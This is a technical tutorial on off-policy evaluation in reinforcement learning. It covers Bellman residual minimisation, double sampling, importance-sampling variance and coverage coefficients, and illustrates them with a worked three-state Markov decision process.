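# Evaluating policies from logged data: double sampling, min-max estimators and marginalized importance sampling compared

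## The evaluation problem, its basic quantities and a small example

Off-policy evaluation estimates how much reward a decision rule would earn, using only records that a different decision rule produced. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each action brings some reward and also changes the situation in which the next action takes place. For example, a hospital might want to use years of treatment records to estimate how patients would fare under a new dosing protocol before trying it on anyone. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) mentions clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as areas where people are part of the environment and are hard to simulate well.

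One can test an image classifier by counting its mistakes on held-out images. With 10,000 independent images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the observed error rate within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence, and the same images can be used to test any other classifier. A log of decisions, by contrast, records only the consequences of the actions the old rule took, while the new rule would have taken other actions and ended up in other situations. Estimating the new rule's performance from the log therefore requires an assumption, and the estimators differ mostly in which assumption they make.

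### Decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a)$ between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and a distribution $d_0$ over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. The process is fully observable, so the log records the full state.

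A policy is a decision rule: $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. The target policy $\pi$ is the rule to evaluate, and the behaviour policy $\mu$ is the rule that produced the log. The quantity to estimate is the expected discounted sum of rewards under the target policy,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes a reward $t$ steps ahead count for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. No discounted sum can exceed $V_{\max}=R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Some papers multiply $J$ by $1-\gamma$ to put it on the scale of a single reward. The definition above leaves that factor out, so formulas from those papers need converting.

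We can compute most quantities by hand in a process with three states, $x$, $u$ and $v$. State $x$ has two actions. Action $a$ leads to $u$ with probability 3/4 and to $v$ otherwise; action $b$ leads to $u$ with probability 1/4 and to $v$ otherwise. States $u$ and $v$ each have one action, which leads back to $x$. The reward is 1 in $u$ and 0 in $v$ and $x$. The process starts in $x$, the discount factor is 1/2, the target policy always takes $a$, and the behaviour policy picks $a$ or $b$ with equal probability.

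Under the target policy a reward can arrive only at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and each time it arrives with probability 3/4. So

$$J(\pi)=\tfrac34\Big(\tfrac12+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{32}+\cdots\Big)=\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac12.$$

This example does not need a sophisticated estimator, because with a few hundred transitions one can estimate each probability by counting and then compute the value in the estimated process. Counting stops working when there are more states than records, as is usual in practice. An estimator then has to generalise from the states in the log to others using some class of functions.

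### Value functions and the Bellman operator

The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return from state $s$ when the first action is $a$ and the target policy makes every choice after that. Averaging it over starting states and the target's first action gives $J(\pi)$. More generally, write $f(s,\pi)$ for $\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)f(s,a)$, the average of $f$ over the target policy's actions in $s$. Any candidate function $f$ then has a value one can read off it,

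$$J_f=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}[f(s,\pi)],$$

and $J_f=J(\pi)$ when $f=Q^\pi$.

In the example, $u$ pays 1 and leads back to $x$, where the target policy is worth 1/2, so $Q^\pi(u)=1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac54$. In the same way $Q^\pi(v)=\tfrac14$. Looking one step ahead from $x$,

$$Q^\pi(x,a)=\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac54+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14\Big)=\tfrac12,\qquad Q^\pi(x,b)=\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac54+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac14\Big)=\tfrac14.$$

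This one-step look-ahead has a name. The Bellman operator $T$ takes a function $f$ and returns the reward plus the discounted expected next value of $f$:

$$(Tf)(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[f(s',\pi)].$$

The Q-function $Q^\pi$ is the only function that satisfies $f=Tf$. Two different functions cannot both satisfy it, because $T$ shrinks the largest difference between any two functions to at most $\gamma$ times its size. The Bellman error of a candidate $f$ is $f-Tf$, a function of state and action that is zero everywhere exactly when $f=Q^\pi$. The Bellman error is convenient because it concerns one step at a time, whereas $Q^\pi$ is a long-run quantity that a log of single steps does not contain.

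Two assumptions about the function class $F$ come up often. Realizability means that $F$ contains the function to be learned, here $Q^\pi$. Bellman completeness requires more, namely that $Tf$ is in $F$ for every $f$ in $F$. This ensures that a method that fits $Tf$ from data can represent $Tf$ for any candidate $f$ it encounters.

For a finite class, completeness implies realizability, since repeated application of $T$ never leaves the class and converges to $Q^\pi$. The converse fails even in the example. The class containing only $Q^\pi$ is complete, because $T$ maps $Q^\pi$ to itself. Adding the zero function keeps the class realizable but makes it incomplete, because $T$ maps the zero function to the reward function, which is 1 at $u$ and 0 elsewhere and is not in the class.

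A larger function class can therefore be worse, which is odd to anyone used to supervised learning, where the standard fix for a poor fit is a richer model. Jiang and Xie stress this point, as does Che (2025) in *A Tutorial*. Jiang and Xie also describe the nature of the completeness assumption as still debated. Completeness holds automatically in some structured problems. If the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action, then $Tf$ is linear in those features for every $f$, so the class of linear functions is complete. It is much harder to know whether a neural network's function class is even close to complete for a real problem.

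### What the log contains

In the theory, the data are usually $n$ independent transitions $(s,a,r,s')$. The pair $(s,a)$ comes from a data distribution $d^D$, the reward is $R(s,a)$, and the next state comes from $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$. The starting distribution $d_0$ is assumed to be known, which is a mild assumption because a sample of starting states would be enough.

Real logs consist of trajectories, in which the next state of one record is the state of the following record. Treating the records as independent removes this dependence from the proofs. Analyses that keep the dependence go back to work by Antos and colleagues in 2008 and need more complicated concentration arguments. The independent model also allows $d^D$ to be any distribution over pairs, including a mixture of several policies' records or a distribution that no policy could generate. An estimator that uses only transitions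 does not need the behaviour policy's probabilities.

This simplification can discard useful information, because it cuts trajectories into separate transitions. Che distinguishes data drawn independently from a fixed distribution from data that a policy generated as whole trajectories, and collects results on which problems a polynomial amount of data can solve. Two of these results differ only in how the data were sampled. Both assume that the class can represent the value function of every policy and that the data cover every policy. Under these assumptions, learning a good policy is intractable in general from independent draws but tractable from complete trajectories. These results concern finding a good policy, so they don't carry over directly to evaluating a fixed one.

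In the running example, the behaviour policy visits $x$ every second step and chooses $a$ and $b$ there with equal probability. It reaches $u$ and $v$ equally often, because $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac12$. A trajectory of any even length therefore contributes, in expectation, a quarter of its records to each of the four pairs $(x,a)$, $(x,b)$, $u$ and $v$, so the data distribution is uniform over them.

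Each record holds one next state, and in a large state space the same state-action pair may never occur twice. The log then can't provide two independent next states for the same pair (double sampling), which matters a good deal for estimating squared Bellman errors.

### Occupancy and the value-error identity

When a candidate $f$ has a small but nonzero Bellman error, a classical way to bound the error in $J_f$ is to consider the worst case. The largest gap between $f$ and $Q^\pi$ is at most the largest Bellman error divided by $1-\gamma$. Using this bound requires controlling the Bellman error at every state and action, including ones that neither policy ever reaches, but a finite sample gives control only on average over the data.

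A sharper answer needs the occupancy of the target policy, the normalised discounted frequency with which it visits each pair:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\Pr_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes these frequencies sum to 1. Since $J(\pi)$ adds up discounted rewards at exactly these frequencies, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[R]/(1-\gamma)$.

Now follow the target policy and add up the discounted Bellman errors it meets along the way. In expectation, the error at step $t$ is $f(s_t,a_t)-r_t-\gamma f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$. Multiply by $\gamma^t$ and sum over $t$:

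$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t f(s_t,a_t)-\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^{t+1}f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})-\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

The second sum is the first one without its opening term, so the two cancel except for $f(s_0,a_0)$, whose expectation is $J_f$. The third sum has expectation $J(\pi)$. Rewriting the discounted sum of Bellman errors as an average over $d^\pi$ gives

$$J_f-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[f(s,a)-(Tf)(s,a)\big].$$

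This equality is exact and holds for every bounded $f$ and any policy. The expectation contains no absolute value or square, so a positive error in one place can offset a negative one elsewhere. Most guarantees for value-based estimators start from this equality. The remaining step is to control the average Bellman error under $d^\pi$ using data from $d^D$.

In the example, the target policy visits $x$ at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so $d^\pi(x,a)=\tfrac12(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\cdots)=\tfrac23$. The remaining third splits three to one between $u$ and $v$, giving 1/4 and 1/12. As a check, $\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[R]=\tfrac14$, and dividing by $1-\gamma=\tfrac12$ gives $J(\pi)=\tfrac12$.

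The occupancy ratio $w^\pi=d^\pi/d^D$ compares the two distributions pair by pair. Other names for it are the density ratio and the marginal importance weight. The full set of numbers is:

| Pair | Reward | $Q^\pi$ | $d^\pi$ | $d^D$ | $w^\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(x,a)$ | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 8/3 |
| $(x,b)$ | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| $u$ | 1 | 5/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| $v$ | 0 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

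The ratio depends on the discounting as well as on the two policies. If the target policy were the behaviour policy, its occupancy would be 1/3 at each of the two $x$ pairs and 1/6 at each of $u$ and $v$. The ratios would then be 4/3 and 2/3 rather than 1, because the process always starts in $x$ and discounting gives more weight to early steps.

Here is a candidate that shows why the ratio matters. Let $f$ agree with $Q^\pi$ everywhere except at $(x,a)$, where it has 1 in place of 1/2. Its value $J_f$ is 1, twice the truth. Its Bellman error is 1/2 at $(x,a)$ and 0 at $(x,b)$. At $u$ and $v$ it is −1/4, because the inflated value of $x$ raises what the one-step look-ahead says those states should be worth. Average these four numbers over the uniform data and the result is exactly zero. A method that checked only the plain average Bellman error on the log would find nothing wrong with a candidate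 that is off by 100%. Under the target's occupancy the average is

$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12-\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14-\tfrac1{12}\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac13-\tfrac1{16}-\tfrac1{48}=\tfrac14,$$

and dividing by 1/2 gives 1/2, the true error. Weighting each logged Bellman error by $w^\pi$ would recover the same 1/4 from the data. Of course that presupposes knowing $w^\pi$, which depends on the transition probabilities and is generally unknown.

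An error at $(x,b)$, by contrast, does not change $J_f$, even if $f(x,b)$ is a million. The target policy never takes $b$, and $Tf$ does not depend on $f(x,b)$.

### Two coverage numbers

Coverage describes how well the log represents what the target policy visits. The simplest measure is the largest occupancy ratio,

$$C_\infty=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)},$$

which is infinite if the target policy visits a pair that the data never contain. Jiang and Xie use it as their basic assumption for evaluation, under the name concentrability coefficient. The other plain measure is the second moment of the ratio under the data distribution, $C_2=\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[(w^\pi)^2]$. In the example $C_\infty=\tfrac83$ and

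$$C_2=\tfrac14\Big(\tfrac{64}{9}+0+1+\tfrac19\Big)=\tfrac{37}{18}\approx2.06.$$

Both enter through the value-error identity. Write $e$ for the Bellman error $f-Tf$ and suppose a method can guarantee that its mean square on the data, $\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[e^2]$, is small. Since $\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[e]=\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[w^\pi e]$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|J_f-J(\pi)|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{C_2\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[e^2]}\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{C_\infty\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[e^2]}.$$

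The last step holds because $C_2$ also equals the average of $w^\pi$ under $d^\pi$, and an average cannot exceed a maximum. For the bad candidate above, the mean squared Bellman error on the data is $\tfrac14(\tfrac14+0+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{16})=\tfrac3{32}$. The bound with $C_\infty$ is exactly 1 and the one with $C_2$ is about 0.88, while the true error is 0.5. Both bounds are loose, but not absurdly so, and unlike the plain average they indicate an error.

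The maximum ratio and the second moment can be much further apart than they are here. Suppose the target policy spends 1% of its discounted time in a region that makes up 0.01% of the data, and the log matches its behaviour well everywhere else. The maximum ratio is then 100, while the second moment is about 2. The small, badly covered region determines the maximum ratio but has little effect on the second moment, so the second moment seems the more sensible measure if the goal is to estimate a single average such as $J(\pi)$.

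Neither number depends on the function class. Finer measures include only the Bellman errors that functions in the class can produce, and they can be finite even when $C_\infty$ is infinite.

The coverage number also depends on the problem, and no estimator can reduce it. In the example, the ratios stay moderate because every path comes back to $x$. Jiang and Xie note that in a tree-shaped process, where each sequence of actions leads to a different state, for any data distribution some policy has a maximum ratio of at least the number of actions raised to the power of the depth.

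### Weighting whole trajectories

The oldest approach to the problem uses neither value functions nor occupancies. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, brought importance sampling, a standard statistical device for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another, to policy evaluation. It needs whole trajectories and the behaviour policy's action probabilities. For a trajectory of $H$ steps, compute the weight

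$$W=\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

multiply it by the trajectory's discounted return $G=\sum_{t<H}\gamma^t r_t$, and average $WG$ over the $n$ trajectories in the log.

The estimate is unbiased for the $H$-step value. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio, so $W$ is the trajectory's probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Averaging $WG$ over the behaviour policy's trajectories therefore gives the average of $G$ over the target policy's trajectories. The only condition is that the behaviour policy gives positive probability to every action the target policy might take. The estimate uses no function class, so it needs no realizability or completeness assumption, and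 the argument does not use the Markov property. If the process never ends, cutting it off after a multiple of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps changes the value little. In the example, stopping after 20 steps changes it by less than one part in a million.

The price is variance. Let $C_A$ be the largest ratio $\pi(a\mid s)/\mu(a\mid s)$ for a single action. The weight can then be as large as $C_A^H$. It is non-negative and has mean 1, so its second moment is at most its maximum, and the variance of $WG$ is at most $V_{\max}^2C_A^H$. Jiang and Xie turn this into an error bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, up to a constant factor:

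$$|\hat J_{\mathrm{IS}}-J(\pi)|\lesssim V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C_A^H\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The dependence on $n$ is the usual square root, but the number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the horizon, a problem known as the "curse of horizon". The exception is when the target policy is very close to the behaviour policy. If $C_A$ is at most $1+1/H$, then $C_A^H$ stays below $e\approx2.72$.

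In the running example, a 20-step trajectory passes through $x$ ten times. Each choice of $a$ multiplies the weight by 2, each choice of $b$ multiplies it by 0, and the single-action states $u$ and $v$ leave it unchanged. The weight is therefore $2^{10}=1{,}024$ with probability 1/1,024, and zero otherwise. (The general bound is $2^{20}$ because it allows for a choice at every step.) With 1,000 trajectories, there is a 38% chance that none takes $a$ all ten times, in which case the estimate is exactly 0. Trajectories that always take $a$ at $x$ have returns with mean 1/2 and variance 1/20, so the variance of $WG$ is about $1{,}024\times0.30-0.25\approx307$. Even though the process has only four state-action pairs, reducing the standard error to 0.05, a tenth of the true value, takes roughly 123,000 trajectories.

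It would be fair to suspect that this is an artefact of a deterministic target policy, which kills a trajectory at the first deviation. It isn't. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, work through a ring of states where each action moves one place left or right. The behaviour policy goes right with probability $\eta$ and the target policy goes left with probability $\eta$. The variance of the weight after $H$ steps is exactly $A^H-1$, with

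$$A=\frac{\eta^3+(1-\eta)^3}{\eta(1-\eta)}.$$

At $\eta=0.4$ the policies disagree only mildly, 40% against 60%, and $A$ is 7/6. After 100 steps the variance is still about 5 million.

Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, proved that this behaviour is general. Under ergodicity and regularity conditions, with single-step ratios bounded above and away from zero, the variance of the trajectory estimator eventually exceeds an exponential function of the horizon. They also showed that the weight of a typical trajectory shrinks towards zero at the rate $e^{-cH}$, where $c$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target policy from the behaviour policy, a measure of how different their action probabilities are. The estimator is right on average only because of rare trajectories with enormous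 weights, and a log of ordinary size will probably contain none of them.

One simple improvement is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. Precup and colleagues describe this weighted version as biased but consistent, and often faster and more stable in practice. In the example, it averages the returns of the trajectories that took $a$ every time. About 20 of those give a standard error of 0.05, but collecting them takes about 20,000 trajectories.

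Their other improvement, per-decision importance sampling, uses the fact that a reward cannot depend on later actions. It multiplies each reward by the ratios up to that point only:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\mu(a_k\mid s_k)}.$$

This remains unbiased and greatly reduces the variance in the running example. The first possible reward has a weight of at most 2 and a discount of 1/2. The next two have maximum weights of 4 and 8 and discounts of 1/8 and 1/32, so the products are at most 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. As the trajectories get longer, the variance per trajectory converges to 11/28, about 0.39, and around 160 trajectories give the same accuracy as 123,000 did before. Liu and colleagues show that the variance grows no faster than the square of the horizon if the largest single-step ratio times the discount factor is at most 1. Here the product is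 $2\times\tfrac12=1$, so the result applies.

That depends on a discount factor as low as 1/2, which few applications would use. With a discount factor of 0.9 in the same process, each further visit to $x$ multiplies the second moment of the corresponding term by $2\times0.9^4\approx1.31$, so the growth is exponential again. The per-decision version can also have higher variance than the plain trajectory estimator, because the terms for different steps can be correlated in ways that increase the variance of their sum. Liu and colleagues constructed a two-step process in which the per-decision variance is 0.245 and the plain trajectory variance is 0.12.

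A cleverer use of trajectory weights cannot avoid the problem in general without using more structure. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2016) considered processes where the state is the entire history, so that two different paths never meet again. They proved a lower bound on the variance of every unbiased estimator for such processes, and the bound includes the squared cumulative weights. Their own doubly robust estimator, which adds a value estimate to the per-decision weights, attains this bound when the value estimate is perfect. Exponential growth in variance is therefore unavoidable for unbiased estimators in these processes. In the three-state example, it results only from weighting whole trajectories, because all 1,024 possible sequences of ten choices pass through the same state $x$, and the largest occupancy ratio is 8/3 at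 any horizon.

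## Squared Bellman error with two sampled next states

Squaring each Bellman error before averaging prevents the cancellation that hid the bad candidate in the plain average. The objective becomes

$$\mathcal{E}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^D}\big[(f(s,a)-(Tf)(s,a))^2\big],$$

and the method of minimising it over a class $F$ goes by the name of Bellman residual minimisation. If $F$ contains $Q^\pi$, the minimum is zero. The approach also turns evaluation into something like ordinary supervised learning, with a single loss that gradient descent can reduce. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, note that for policy evaluation with linear functions the loss is a strongly convex quadratic, whereas methods that apply the Bellman operator repeatedly may not converge once they have to approximate its output.

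The trouble is estimating $\mathcal{E}(f)$ from a log, since $(Tf)(s,a)$ averages over all possible next states and each record shows only one.

### What goes wrong with one next state

The obvious approach is to put the observed next state in place of the average. This gives the one-sample residual

$$\delta_f=f(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi),$$

whose mean, for a given state and action, is exactly the Bellman error. The mean of its square is something else. For any random quantity, the mean of the square equals the square of the mean plus the variance. Only $s'$ is random here, so

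$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_f^2\mid s,a]=(f-Tf)^2(s,a)+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{s'}[f(s',\pi)].$$

The variance term doesn't shrink as the log grows, so more data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The same problem arises when inferring rewards from observed choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves the same identity for a Bellman operator with a soft maximum over actions, which economists and machine learning researchers use for that task.

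Ordinary regression also has a variance term, but it is harmless. If $h(X)$ predicts a label $Y$, the mean squared error is the squared distance from $h(X)$ to the best prediction, plus the noise in $Y$. The noise is the same for every $h$, so the $h$ that minimises the total also minimises the squared distance. In the Bellman case the "label" is $r+\gamma f(s',\pi)$, which contains the candidate $f$. Jiang and Xie explain that a candidate can therefore have a lower loss because its label is less noisy.

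This happens in the three-state example. The only random transitions are those out of $x$, where the next value is $f(u)$ or $f(v)$ with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, in one order for action $a$ and in the other for $b$. Either way its variance is $\tfrac{3}{16}(f(u)-f(v))^2$. Half the records start at $x$ and $\gamma^2=\tfrac14$, so the variance term in the total loss is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac3{16}\,(f(u)-f(v))^2=\tfrac{3}{128}\,(f(u)-f(v))^2.$$

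For the true Q-function the gap between $u$ and $v$ is 1 and the loss is 3/128. Narrowing the gap slightly costs little in squared Bellman error, because that error starts from zero, and it reduces the variance straight away. Setting the derivatives of the whole loss to zero gives the minimiser:

| | True Q-function | Minimiser of the one-sample loss |
|---|---|---|
| $f(x,a)$ | 1/2 | 9/19 ≈ 0.474 |
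| $f(x,b)$ | 1/4 | 5/19 ≈ 0.263 |
| $f(u)$ | 5/4 | 22/19 ≈ 1.158 |
| $f(v)$ | 1/4 | 6/19 ≈ 0.316 |
| Mean squared Bellman error | 0 | 9/2888 ≈ 0.003 |
| Variance term | 3/128 ≈ 0.023 | 6/361 ≈ 0.017 |
| One-sample loss | 3/128 ≈ 0.023 | 3/152 ≈ 0.020 |

The estimate of $J(\pi)$ is therefore 0.474, however many records the log contains, while the true value is 0.5. The value-error identity gives the same error. The minimiser has Bellman errors of −3/38 at $u$ and +3/38 at $v$, the target policy visits $u$ three times as often as $v$, and the weighted sum is −1/38.

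The function class doesn't cause the error, since the minimisation above runs over all functions on the four pairs, a class that is both realizable and Bellman complete. The 5% error grows with the discount factor, and at $\gamma=0.9$ the same process and data distribution give an estimate about 13% too low.

### Baird's product of two residuals

Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, studied gradient descent on the squared Bellman error, and Jiang and Xie credit him with both identifying the bias and proposing a remedy. Draw two next states $s'_1$ and $s'_2$ independently from $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$, compute a residual from each, and multiply them instead of squaring one:

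$$\big(f(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s'_1,\pi)\big)\big(f(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s'_2,\pi)\big).$$

Given the state and action, the two residuals are independent and each has mean $(f-Tf)(s,a)$, the Bellman error. Their product therefore has mean $(f-Tf)^2(s,a)$, with no variance term. Averaging the product over state-action pairs drawn from $d^D$ gives an unbiased estimate of $\mathcal{E}(f)$. For gradient descent, one multiplies the first residual by the gradient of the second.

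For the true Q-function at $(x,a)$, the residual is −1/8 if the next state is $u$ and 3/8 if it is $v$. With two draws, the product of the residuals is 1/64 with probability 9/16 (both $u$), −3/64 with probability 6/16 (one of each) and 9/64 with probability 1/16 (both $v$). The product averages to zero, which is correct because the true Q-function has no Bellman error. The square of a single residual averages 3/64.

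Baird's estimate multiplies two errors instead of squaring one, so it can be negative. For the true Q-function, it will be negative on many samples. With few samples and a flexible function class, the empirical loss may have no minimiser, because it can decrease without limit in some direction.

Maillard, Munos and colleagues (2010), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Bellman Residual Minimization*, worked out when this stops being a problem for linear functions. They assume a simulator that returns the reward and two independent next states for any state and action. They draw $n$ states independently from a distribution $\mu$ that the user chooses, take the target policy's action in each, and fit a state-value function as a weighted sum of $d$ features by minimising the average product of residuals. The minimiser solves a system of $d$ linear equations.

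They assume that the features are bounded and linearly independent under $\mu$, in the sense that the smallest eigenvalue $\nu$ of the features' second-moment matrix is positive. They also need a finite coverage number $C_\mu$, which becomes infinite if the target policy can wander into states that $\mu$ misses. Once $n$ exceeds a threshold proportional to $C_\mu^4/(\nu^2(1-\gamma)^4)$, the minimiser exists, is unique with probability at least $1-\delta$, and satisfies

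$$\mathcal{E}(\hat f)\le\inf_{f\in F}\mathcal{E}(f)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{2d\log2+6\log(16/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is now an average over $\mu$, and $c$ depends on the reward range, the feature size, $\nu$, $C_\mu$ and $\gamma$. The result doesn't require the class to contain the true value function. If it doesn't, the first term on the right is the price.

The bound applies to the squared Bellman error, and the error in the value function is at most $C_\mu/(1-\gamma)$ times the square root of that error. So even when the class is realizable, the guaranteed value error shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$, and halving it takes sixteen times as many samples. In least-squares regression, the squared error shrinks at roughly $1/n$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ here. The usual proof of the faster rate requires a non-negative empirical loss, but the loss here can be negative. Maillard and colleagues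 left open whether a faster rate is possible in this setting.

The slow rate may well be an artefact of the proof, at least when the number of features is fixed. The entries of the linear system are sample averages, so the fitted coefficients should have error of order $1/\sqrt n$. The excess loss is quadratic in that error, so it should be of order $1/n$. Kang and Jang (2025), in *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization*, list later analyses of Bellman residual minimisation that reach $1/n$ under assumptions, such as Bellman completeness, that Maillard and colleagues don't make.

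The constants are also very large. If each state of the running example has its own indicator feature and the three states are drawn uniformly, the threshold on $n$ for 95% confidence is at least 500 million, even though counting a few hundred transitions would be enough for this process. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the error scales, but not for deciding how much data to collect.

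### Finding a second next state

Anyone with a simulator can draw as many next states as they like, but they can also run the target policy in the simulator and average its returns, which requires no function class or Bellman equation. So for estimating a single number such as $J(\pi)$, Baird's estimator is available mainly where it isn't needed. Maillard and colleagues instead used it to estimate a value function over many states, as one step in a loop that improves the policy.

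A log contains a second sampled next state for a state-action pair only if that pair happens to recur. If a million records are spread evenly over $10^{12}$ state-action pairs, the expected number of matches between two records is about one half, and with continuous states it is zero. Real logs are less even, so some state-action pairs do recur. But the number of matches at each one grows with the square of its frequency, so an average over matches would mostly measure the Bellman error at the most common state-action pairs. If every state-action pair recurs often, the problem is small enough that we can estimate the transition probabilities by counting.

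We can avoid this by fitting a second function to estimate the variance term and subtracting the estimate, which needs only single transitions. Two less demanding methods also work for problems with the right structure.

Zhu and Ying (2019), in *Borrowing From the Future*, make up the missing sample from the next step of the same trajectory. Suppose a trajectory passes through $s_m$, $s_{m+1}$ and $s_{m+2}$. If the process behaves in much the same way at $s_{m+1}$ as at $s_m$, then the displacement $s_{m+2}-s_{m+1}$ is nearly a fresh draw of the displacement from $s_m$, and

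$$s'_{m+1}\approx s_m+(s_{m+2}-s_{m+1})$$

can serve as the second next state. Their analysis covers processes that move in small random steps. In a time step of length $\epsilon$, the state shifts by a drift proportional to $\epsilon$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and both the drift and the noise level change slowly from state to state. If the drift, the noise level, the value function and enough of their derivatives are bounded, the borrowed loss differs from the true one by an amount of order $\epsilon^2$. The one-sample loss has a bias of order $\epsilon$, since that is the size of the variance of the next value, so borrowing gains one power of the time step.

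Zhu and Ying tested this on a circular state space with $\epsilon=0.1$, a discount factor of 0.9 and a small neural network, using a single trajectory of a million steps. The one-sample method had a rather large error. The borrowing methods came much closer to a reference method that draws a true second sample from the known dynamics. They also ran a min-max method, which trains a second network alongside the first, from five random initialisations, and only one run converged within 1,000 steps. On a ring of 32 discrete states, the borrowing methods and the min-max method did about equally well. These toy problems satisfy the smoothness condition by construction, so they provide little evidence of how often real processes satisfy it.

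The trick is also harder to use off-policy. Zhu and Ying evaluate a fixed policy from its own trajectory. In a log from another policy, the action at $s_{m+1}$ usually differs from the action at $s_m$, so the borrowed displacement reflects the wrong action. The trick also works only if states can be subtracted. In the running example, the step after $x\to u$ is $u\to x$, which gives no information about where else $x$ might have led.

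Deterministic transitions also avoid the bias. A second next state would be identical to the first, so the variance term is zero and the square of one residual is exact. Random rewards are harmless here because their variance doesn't depend on the candidate. A random target policy is also harmless if $f(s',\pi)$ is computed as an average over the policy's actions, but replacing that average with a single sampled action would bring the bias back. Lee and Yang credit Saleh and Jiang with developing Bellman residual minimisation for deterministic environments, including an account of what happens when some randomness is present.

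Text generation by a language model fits this description. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, used this to train models on mathematical reasoning, with the model's raw output scores as the Q-function. Since the reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete, they add up the residuals over the whole response and square the sum, instead of squaring each one. They prove that, with data from any policy, the method converges to the best policy under a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The proof needs realizability but not Bellman completeness.

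In their experiments on six mathematics benchmarks, it scored 1.3 percentage points higher on average than GRPO, a standard policy-gradient method. It also outperformed PPO, another policy-gradient method, while using 22.5% less training time and 33% less GPU memory. These results concern learning a policy rather than evaluating one from a log, but they show that the one-sample loss can work at scale where its bias is absent. In a conversation of several turns, transitions are no longer deterministic, because the next state includes the user's reply, which is random.

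### The dispute over Bellman error as an objective

Even if $\mathcal{E}(f)$ could be estimated without bias, it may not be the right quantity to minimise. Sutton and Barto argue in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the Bellman error isn't learnable when the learner sees states only through features, because the same function can have different Bellman errors under two processes that generate exactly the same feature-level data.

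We can modify the running example to show this. Suppose state $x$ has four hidden versions, and every arrival at $x$, including the start, lands in one of them uniformly at random. Action $a$ leads to $u$ from three of the versions and to $v$ from the fourth. Action $b$ leads to $u$ from one version and to $v$ from the other three. The log records only "$x$", so its records have the same distribution as before, and $J(\pi)$ is still 1/2.

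Each version's transitions out of $x$ are deterministic, so what was variance in the old process is now part of the squared Bellman error. For any function that can't distinguish the versions, the squared Bellman error in the new process equals the one-sample loss in the old one. The old Q-function has a squared Bellman error of 0 in the old process and 3/128 in the new one, and we can't tell which value is right from any amount of such data. Minimising the true squared Bellman error in the new process gives an estimate of 9/19, or about 0.474, so Baird's two samples would lead to that estimate even if they were drawn from the full hidden state.

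The reply to the objection is that a fully observable process has its whole state logged, so the log would show which version of $x$ occurred. The distribution of the records then determines the Bellman error of every function wherever there is data. Estimating that error from finitely many records still requires an assumption about some function class, and Jiang and Xie interpret the objection as being about this requirement.

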